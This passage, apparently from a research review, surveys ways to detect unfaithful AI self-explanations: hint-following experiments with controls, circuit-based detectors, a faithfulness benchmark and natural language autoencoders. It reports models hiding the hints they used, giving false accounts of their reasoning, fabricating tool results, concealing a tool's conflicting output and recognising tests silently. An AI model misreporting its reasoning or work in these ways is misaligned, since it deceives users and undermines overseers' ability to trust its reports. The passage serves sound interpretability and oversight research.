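Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular option was correct. That option was always wrong. Models sometimes choose it anyway, so Eftekharizadeh also ran each question without the sentence and measured the difference:

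$$\text{effect} = P(\text{named option} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{named option} \mid \text{no hint})$$

In three of the models, the probability was about 22% without the hint and between 86% and 90% with it. The hint had a smaller effect on the fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added later:

| Model | Effect of the hint (points) | Explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
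| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.37% |

These are self-explanations, like Claude's account of its addition. After the model answered, the prompt asked why it had chosen that option, and the model wrote up to 48 tokens. This limit may have hidden some mentions of the hint. A search through all 8,464 explanations found eight mentions that an automatic detector had missed, and seven of these broke off just before the word that would have identified the expert.

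The question was always about the option named in the hint, even when the model had chosen a different one. Qwen3-8B's explanations mentioned the expert in 16.7% of those cases, but in only 3.1% of the cases where it had followed the hint. The overall rate of 6.4% therefore overstates how often its explanations acknowledged the expert's influence.

### Three kinds of evidence and their controls

Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of evidence that a model uses the hint when it explains its answer. All three can produce large effects for reasons unrelated to the hint, so each needs a control. The control repeats the test under conditions as similar as possible, but without the information about which option the hint named. Only the part of the effect that exceeds the control is evidence that the model used that information.

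**Attribution** looks for the model components that contribute most to an effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 of 476 components accounted for 2.42 times as much of the hint's effect on the explanation as random sets of 24. These components may carry the hint, but components that help the model write any fluent sentence would also score highly.

The control used random sets of components of the same kinds and from the same layers. Eftekharizadeh required the top components to account for at least twice as much of the effect as these random sets on a separate group of questions. The ratio was 1.85, and the effect was also too small relative to its variation. The method did find a strong effect in an earlier experiment with a different hint, where the top 24 components accounted for 91% of the hint's effect on the *answer*, 2.85 times as much as random sets.

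**Transport between runs** is a form of activation patching. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, and measured the change in the probabilities of the explanation's first word. The change is scaled so that 1 equals the change caused by rewriting the hint to name a different wrong option.

Activations from a run with the original hint gave a score of 0.194, which looks like a substantial effect. The control copied them from a run in which the hint named another option, and that gave 0.189. The average of the two scores is the general effect of inserting activations from another run, and half their difference is the part that depends on the hint:

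$$\text{general} = \frac{0.194 + 0.189}{2} = 0.1915 \qquad \text{specific} = \frac{0.189 - 0.194}{2} = -0.0025$$

Almost all of the effect was therefore general. Eftekharizadeh traced it to a setup mistake that copied activations from the hint's tokens to tokens in other parts of the text. After a correction, the difference between the two hints was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022, so the hint may still have a small effect but is unlikely to have a large one. Both this test and the attribution test of explanations covered only Qwen3-1.7B.

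**Recovery of a direction** was the main test, and Eftekharizadeh ran it on all four models. It treats the activations at one point in the model as the sum of a part that depends on the question, a part that depends on the option in the hint, and noise:

$$h = \alpha_{\text{question}} + \beta_{\text{option}} + \varepsilon$$

Suppose the hint names option C in one run and option D in another. Subtracting the first run's activations from the second's cancels the part that depends on the question and leaves $\beta_D - \beta_C$, plus noise. Over many questions, these differences give a direction in the activations for the change from C to D. On new questions, such directions predicted the differences between hints with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97.

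As with probes, an accurate prediction isn't evidence that the model uses the direction. A hint that is part of the text is easy to read from the early layers, where these directions worked best. Eftekharizadeh therefore edited the activations in two ways, by erasing their component along the direction and by replacing that component with its value from the run with the other hint.

The controls used the same edits along two other directions. One was a random direction that matched the general pattern of the model's activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure as the real direction, but with the option labels scrambled.

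### The strongest case

The hint direction had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where its $R^2$ was 0.95. Erasing the direction changed the probabilities by 0.28% as much as changing the hint itself did. This effect was tiny but clearly different from zero, and it was reliably greater than the effect of the random direction in all three repetitions, each with new control directions.

The direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, although it contained no information about which option the hint had named. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the fitting procedure. The edits along the two directions were of similar size, so the scrambled direction didn't do well just because it changed the activations more. With only the random control, the effect could have looked like evidence that the model used the hint.

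Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that a control must reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the top of the confidence interval, so Llama-3.2-3B failed. This threshold is a matter of judgement, and the remaining 24% to 39% of the effect may not be noise, since it differed reliably from zero in two of the three repetitions. This control isn't perfect either, because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared.

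The other two original models gave weaker results. Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect of the hint direction. Qwen3-8B showed one when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the hint itself.

### The model that passed

Llama-3.2-1B passed the test that replaced the component but not the one that erased it. Replacing the component had only 0.047% of the effect of actually changing the hint, but this was clearly different from zero. The direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 16% to 23% of the replacement's effect, and the random direction reproduced 1% to 4%.

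Eftekharizadeh gives two reasons why the model may have passed without using the hint's identity. One is that the edits along the hint direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. A larger edit should have a larger effect, even if the direction meant nothing.

The other reason is that changing the hint also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer. The model has to explain the same answer, say C, in both cases. The expert agrees with that answer if the original hint names C, but disagrees if the new hint names D. The model may be responding to this disagreement rather than to the particular option. To separate the two, researchers would need to change the option without changing whether the expert agrees, for example by comparing two hints that both name options other than C.

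The results for Llama-3.2-1B also show why it helps to fix the rules in advance. In a preliminary group of questions, erasing the hint direction had an effect of 0.18%, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. In the final test, the estimate was −0.06% and the interval included zero. If Eftekharizadeh had stopped after the preliminary group, Llama-3.2-1B would have looked like a second positive result.

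### Why a failed control doesn't rule out use

When a result fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes that the model's use of the hint is "not established". The model may still have access to the hint while it explains its answer, because the direction test changed only one direction at one token in an early layer. The hint's words were still in the prompt, so the model could read them again through attention. It could also use information stored elsewhere or in a more complicated form.

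The scale for these tests depends on the explanation being somewhat sensitive to the hint, because rewriting the hint changes the probabilities of the first word. It is unclear where in the model this change happens, and whether it depends on the named option or on the disagreement.

The effects on the wording were also too small to be informative. In one repetition with Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of the 2,010 measured effects on the wording were exactly zero. The edits may still have had some influence, because a model that always chooses its most likely word can write the same text even when the probabilities change slightly.

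### Applying the standard to 36 + 59

Nobody has published an assessment of Claude's addition by this standard, so we can only infer conclusions from the existing interventions. Whether Claude used certain features to calculate 95 is also a separate question from whether it used information from this calculation when it explained its answer.

In the journal citation, replacing the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9" changed the last digit of the year as predicted. This is the best control for the calculation and good evidence that the feature's identity matters, although it comes from a citation rather than the sum.

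For the sum itself, the interventions on the two paths partly serve as controls for each other. Suppressing either path left the other mostly intact, whereas a general disturbance would have damaged both.

The published addition experiments lack a comparison in which unrelated features in the same layers are suppressed by the same amount. Without it, we don't know how much of the change from 95 to 98 came from suppressing "_6" in particular.

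Swapping in "_4 + _1" to remove the carry would need a control. If the swap made the first digit less likely to be 9, the cause might be the missing carry or the disturbance from inserting any other feature. Researchers could measure that disturbance by also swapping in "_8 + _7", which has the same last digit, 5, but produces a carry. If the first swap lowered the probability of a 9 by 12 percentage points and the second by 10, only 2 points would be specific to the carry.

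No one has published interventions on Claude's explanation, so whether it uses the original calculation is "not established". Either way, if Claude didn't carry when it calculated 95, its claim that it did is false.

### A model that never mentions its hints

In *Believe it or Not*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Singhal and Kumar examined a model they had deliberately made unfaithful. The model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 1B, uses hints in multiple-choice questions but never mentions them in its chain of thought and invents plausible reasons instead. It answers 98% of questions correctly with a hint and 38% without one.

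They tried to detect the change with cross-layer transcoders trained on the original Gemma. These transcoders should reproduce the altered model's activations poorly wherever that model computes something new. Researchers can therefore look for changes without training a new transcoder or knowing what the new computation does, if they have the original model for comparison.

The largest errors were in layers 20 to 23. Singhal and Kumar also found two features that were active on every prompt they tested in the altered model but never in the original, and suggest that these may help hide the use of hints. The pattern of errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model hides hints in the same way whether or not the hints are correct.

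However, the transcoders couldn't distinguish the use of hints from harmless changes in the format of the answers. About a tenth of the total change in the signal was specific to hints. The format changes would appear with both kinds of prompt, so they could account for much of the high correlation. The two new features could also be related to the format. A useful control would be another version of Gemma with the same new format but no tendency to use or hide hints. Without this control, the detector could flag a model that had only learned to lay out its answers differently.

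## Automatic detectors of unfaithful reasoning

Tracing circuits by hand is too slow for checking thousands of explanations. An automatic detector would use the activations behind a piece of reasoning to classify it, without an expert reading each circuit graph. Researchers have built several such tools, but the meaning of a tool's output depends on what it was trained to predict.

### Graphs of wrong steps

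In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a detector of wrong reasoning steps for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder and built an attribution graph for every step in a chain of thought. They described each graph with statistics rather than interpreting its features. These statistics included how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. They then trained a classifier to identify wrong steps from the statistics.

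In the arithmetic test, a program labeled each step correct or wrong, since a step like "15 + 7 = 22" is easy to check. CRV scored 92.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 means that CRV ranks every wrong step as more suspicious than every correct one. The best alternative, a score calculated from the model's outputs, reached 76.5, and ordinary probes reached about 54. But when set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, CRV also flagged 37% of the correct ones.

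The researchers also trained CRV on one kind of problem and tested it on another. The other kinds were logical expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words:

| CRV trained on | Score on arithmetic | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Logical expressions | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best alternative to CRV | 76.5 | 62.6 |

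After training on bare arithmetic, CRV did worse on arithmetic word problems than a method that needs no graphs. The signs of a mistake seem to differ from task to task, so CRV works well only on tasks that already have labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues also think it takes too much computation for routine use, and present it as a way to study errors.

In one of the CRV paper's examples, Llama had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After correctly adding 5 and 9, it wrote 7 × 14 = 98, which skips the second addition. CRV flagged this step, and the researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they switched it off, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. The step CRV flagged here was incorrect, though, and a correct step isn't necessarily a faithful one.

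The intervention suggests that the model did start multiplying too early, as its working showed. The step was wrong but probably faithful, so a detector of unfaithful reasoning should not have flagged it. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 is unfaithful but contains no wrong steps, so even a perfect detector of wrong steps would accept it.

### Comparing the working with the circuit

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect unfaithfulness itself in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Their method, CIE-Scorer, builds one graph from the model's circuits and another from its written reasoning, then measures how much the two differ.

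It begins by choosing a few tokens in each sentence, because tracing them all would take too much memory. It drops the tokens the model was most certain about. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the sentence and the model's next predictions change. The importance of a token is

$$I = N(1 + \beta H)$$

where $N$ is the size of that change and $H$ is the model's uncertainty, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is usually 0.5. Suppose a sentence reads "So 5 × 0.8 = 4" (the values here are invented). The model could easily have begun with another word, so "So" might have an uncertainty of 1, but replacing it changes little, say 0.1. Its importance is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. Replacing 0.8 changes the result, so that token might have a change of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.4, which gives 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96.

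Next, CIE-Scorer traces a small circuit through the chosen tokens of each sentence. A neural network compresses each circuit into a list of numbers, which becomes a node of the internal graph. For the external graph, the method averages the model's activations at one middle layer over all the tokens in each sentence. In both graphs, each sentence links to the next one and to later sentences that resemble it.

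The distance between the graphs is the cost of the best match between their sentences:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[\alpha\,(A_{ij} - B_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x_i - y_k \rVert^2\right] \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

The lists of numbers $x_i$ and $y_k$ represent sentence $i$ in one graph and sentence $k$ in the other. $A_{ij}$ and $B_{kl}$ are the strengths of the links between sentences within each graph, and $\pi$ records how much of each sentence in one graph the method matches with each sentence in the other. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the links count compared with the sentences. If the distance exceeds a threshold, CIE-Scorer classifies the working as unfaithful.

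The external graph also consists of activations, so CIE-Scorer does not directly compare what the model did with what it wrote. It never checks a claim such as "I carried the 1" by looking for a carry in the model's computation.

The distance also depends on training. People had labelled each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful, and the networks learned to make the distance $s$ small for the first group and large for the second:

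$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the label is faithful} \\ \max(0,\, m - s) & \text{if the label is unfaithful} \end{cases}$$

With a margin $m$ of 1, a distance of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.3 for a faithful chain of thought and 0.7 for an unfaithful one. The method would learn to separate the two groups by any difference in the activations, even one unrelated to a mismatch.

### Results on four sets of questions

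The labels come from an earlier benchmark, *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Xu Shen led both the benchmark and CIE-Scorer. The benchmark contains more than 1,000 chains of thought by four models, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. CIE-Scorer's results are for the chains of thought by Llama 3.1 8B.

The comparison that matters most is with methods that see only the text, because they need no access to the model. In the table, judge A is a language model that scores the written working against a rubric, and the CIE-Scorer study uses it as a baseline. Judge B, which assesses the working as a whole, appears only in the earlier benchmark study. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unfaithful cases caught, and 100 is perfect:

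| Questions | CIE-Scorer accuracy | Judge A accuracy | CIE-Scorer F1 | Judge A F1 | Judge B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% | 60.8 | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| Misconceptions | 78.0% | 61.1% | 71.5 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 72.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Biology (HLE-Bio) | 78.0% | 70.2% | 79.7 | 69.2 | 79.2 |

These figures come from the study's main comparison. A second table, which shows results for the method with some parts removed, appears to have the AQuA and biology columns swapped. The main comparison is probably right, because it matches the improvement over CRV on AQuA that the study reports elsewhere. The text also gives the accuracy gain on AQuA as 5.4 points, but the table gives 3.3.

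Shen and colleagues describe CIE-Scorer as the best method on all four sets, which is true only among the methods they compared. Judge B did much better than CIE-Scorer on logic and nearly the same on biology.

On AQuA, the set closest to arithmetic, CIE-Scorer beats judge A by only 3.3 points. The benchmark has just 100 AQuA questions, so the difference is about three chains of thought. The researchers may not have scored both methods on the same chains, because CIE-Scorer's accuracies are all whole percentages, while judge A's 73.7% is impossible with exactly 100 cases.

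The annotators labelled 22% of Llama's reasoning on AQuA unfaithful. On the full set, a detector that labelled everything faithful would therefore be right 78% of the time, slightly more often than CIE-Scorer, which was right 77.0% of the time. The test set may have contained a larger share of unfaithful cases. If the share was only 22%, an accuracy of 77.0% would limit F1 to about 66, unless the researchers averaged F1 over both labels.

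CIE-Scorer also transfers poorly to and from AQuA. Its F1 in these transfers was mostly less than half of what it scored after training on the same dataset it was tested on. Training on AQuA gave an F1 of 72.8 on AQuA, and half of that is 36.4, slightly below the 37.4 from random guessing. Transfer between some of the other datasets was much better. For example, CIE-Scorer did as well on logic after training on biology as after training on logic.

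The method needed about half as much memory for tracing as CRV, which ran out of memory on two of the four sets. When retrained on the faithfulness labels, CRV reached only 63.0% accuracy on AQuA. Both methods are also subject to errors in the transcoders they use.

### What the annotators could see

CIE-Scorer's accuracy of 77% means that its verdicts matched the labels 77% of the time. Shen and colleagues describe a model's internal reasoning as "unobservable", so their two annotators judged each chain of thought from its text, looking for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals, and working that discusses only the option the model chose.

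After the annotators discussed the doubtful cases and discarded those they couldn't settle, their agreement ranged from 81 to 97, depending on the questions. On this scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The scores suggest the annotators applied the same criteria, but annotators can agree about a text and still be wrong about the computation behind it.

One of the benchmark's examples asks what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep", concluded that it had never stood for a phrase such as "Cessation Of Motor Activity", and chose the correct answer. The annotators labelled this unfaithful because they thought the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. Another reader might think the conclusion follows from the Greek origin. Either way, the label doesn't depend on what happened inside the model.

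Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 shows none of the listed signs. It skips no steps, doesn't contradict itself and reaches the right answer, so an annotator who followed the instructions would probably label it faithful. A detector that correctly flagged the explanation, because Claude's computation didn't include the carry it described, would then be scored as wrong.

The labels separate faithfulness from correctness. Of 1,183 chains of thought, 185 had a correct answer but unfaithful working, and 189 had a wrong answer but faithful working. A detector that only recognised correct answers would disagree with the labels in 32% of cases.

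Labels of this kind also favour text-based methods. A language-model judge can check the same text as the annotators for the same signs. A method that uses activations may succeed in the same way, because a skipped step in the text probably leaves some trace in the activations. Researchers could test whether circuits add anything by training a similar classifier on the external graph alone, but the published variants of CIE-Scorer don't include this control.

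Better labels would come from models whose method researchers already know. Candidates include small networks that add by carrying and the Gemma model that Singhal and Kumar trained to use hints without mentioning them. Shen and colleagues plan to check their visible signs against evidence from inside the models.

### How many alarms would be right

Even with perfect labels, most alarms can be mistaken when false explanations are rare, as in the earlier example of 50 in 1,000. Suppose now that a detector catches 80% of false explanations and correctly passes 80% of faithful ones, and that 5% of all explanations are again false. (These figures are also assumptions.) The share of alarms that are right is then

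$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 17\%$$

If 50 of 1,000 explanations were false, the detector would raise 230 alarms, of which 40 would be right, and it would miss the other 10 false explanations. If 22% were false, as the annotators judged for Llama on AQuA, 53% of its alarms would be right.

The best way to make the detector's alarms more reliable is to reduce false alarms. If it flagged 1% of faithful explanations instead of 20%, about 81% of its alarms would be right. CRV is far from this on arithmetic. When set to catch 95% of wrong steps, it also flags 37% of correct ones, so if one step in 20 were wrong, only about 12% of its alarms would be right.

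A detector with many false alarms could still help someone choose which explanations to examine closely. If it flagged 230 out of 1,000, they would only have to trace those 230, though this would still take 460 hours at two hours each.

The rate of false accounts in arithmetic is unknown. If Claude says it carried the 1 on every sum that needs a carry, but never actually carries, nearly all of those accounts are false. A detector that flagged every such account would then appear highly accurate, even if it examined none of them.

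### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a description instead of a score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations at a single token and layer and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor predicts the activations from this text alone.

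If $h$ is the original list of activations, $V$ the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor, training tries to reduce the error

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The verbaliser gets a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction, and the reconstructor learns to use the text better. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to supply the correct description, which is unknown for most activations.

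Starting from unmodified copies of the model led to nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each passage of text it read, Opus described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end. After this initial training, the reconstructions captured about 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

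### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic has used NLAs to examine new models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if it had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

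The descriptions also suggested that models often recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading such figures as the model's degree of belief, because they depend on arbitrary choices, such as counting a response if any of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign.

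In another test with a known right answer, an automated auditor investigated the variant of Claude trained to appease automatic scorers. With an NLA but no access to the model's training data, the auditor found the underlying cause of the model's behaviour in only 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested something closer to an invented explanation. They set 62 impossible office tasks for Qwen3-8B, such as looking up a record with a broken tool, and kept the cases in which the model reliably made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the model's activations revealed this with phrases such as "mock license records". When the model had made nothing up, only about 1% of descriptions wrongly suggested that it had. But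 the detection rate varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

The researchers had less success with hints. In this test, Qwen saw a mark beside a wrong option and then answered the question wrongly, and a language model had to judge from the description whether the mark had caused the error. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without the hint.

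### Descriptions that are themselves invented

The verbaliser is a language model, and it also produces false claims about the text. Its output for a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such claims occur at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

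In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that invented claims increase during ordinary training, and propose a different training signal that limits this increase in three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vaguer. Doing it only for a short period at the end worked better.

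Researchers can catch false claims about a text by reading the text, but they can't check claims about a model's reasoning this way, and a good reconstruction doesn't prove those claims either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a similar method by Chalnev produced descriptions that identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

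Suppose the verbaliser describes Claude's activations as "adding 36 and 59, carrying the 1 to reach 95". The reconstructor could recover the activations for that sum from this description, even if Claude never carried. The false detail might also help if the verbaliser mentioned carrying for every sum whose last digits add up to 10 or more. Training would then reward the same textbook explanation that Claude gave.

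Interventions offer some protection. In the couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes elsewhere in it. They then reconstructed the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The intervention succeeded about half the time, with the model ending its line in "mouse" or "house". For a sum, researchers could delete the carry from the description and see whether the model's answer changes from 95 to 85.

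### NLAs and arithmetic

In an arithmetic case described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this. In the graph, "ends in 91" features that were active while Claude read the problem outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

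The NLA helped show where an answer had come from here, which Claude's reply had concealed. It didn't show how Claude calculated 491. The researchers write that NLAs currently can't provide insight into the algorithms a model implements, and testing the claim "I carried the 1" requires that insight.

Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested whether NLAs for open models can reveal how a model solves competition problems when it doesn't write out its reasoning. They concluded that the answer is "possibly, but definitely not reliably". They doubt that the reconstructions are precise enough to track the small differences between activations that the details of this reasoning may depend on.

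Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on 4,913 maths problems. Qwen answered each one immediately, and the NLA produced five descriptions of the activations just before the answer. A problem counted as a success if a language model found a plausible method in at least one description. Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 would pass this test, because that is a plausible method. The score also fell later in the NLA's training while its reconstructions were still improving, which suggests that the training signal doesn't particularly reward describing the method.

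A stricter test is possible because Anthropic has trained an NLA for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers could apply it at the equals sign for many sums, with and without carries, and compare its descriptions with the traced circuit. They would need a rule that distinguishes "about 92 and ending in 5" from "carried the 1", since both are plausible routes to 95. No such comparison appears to have been published.
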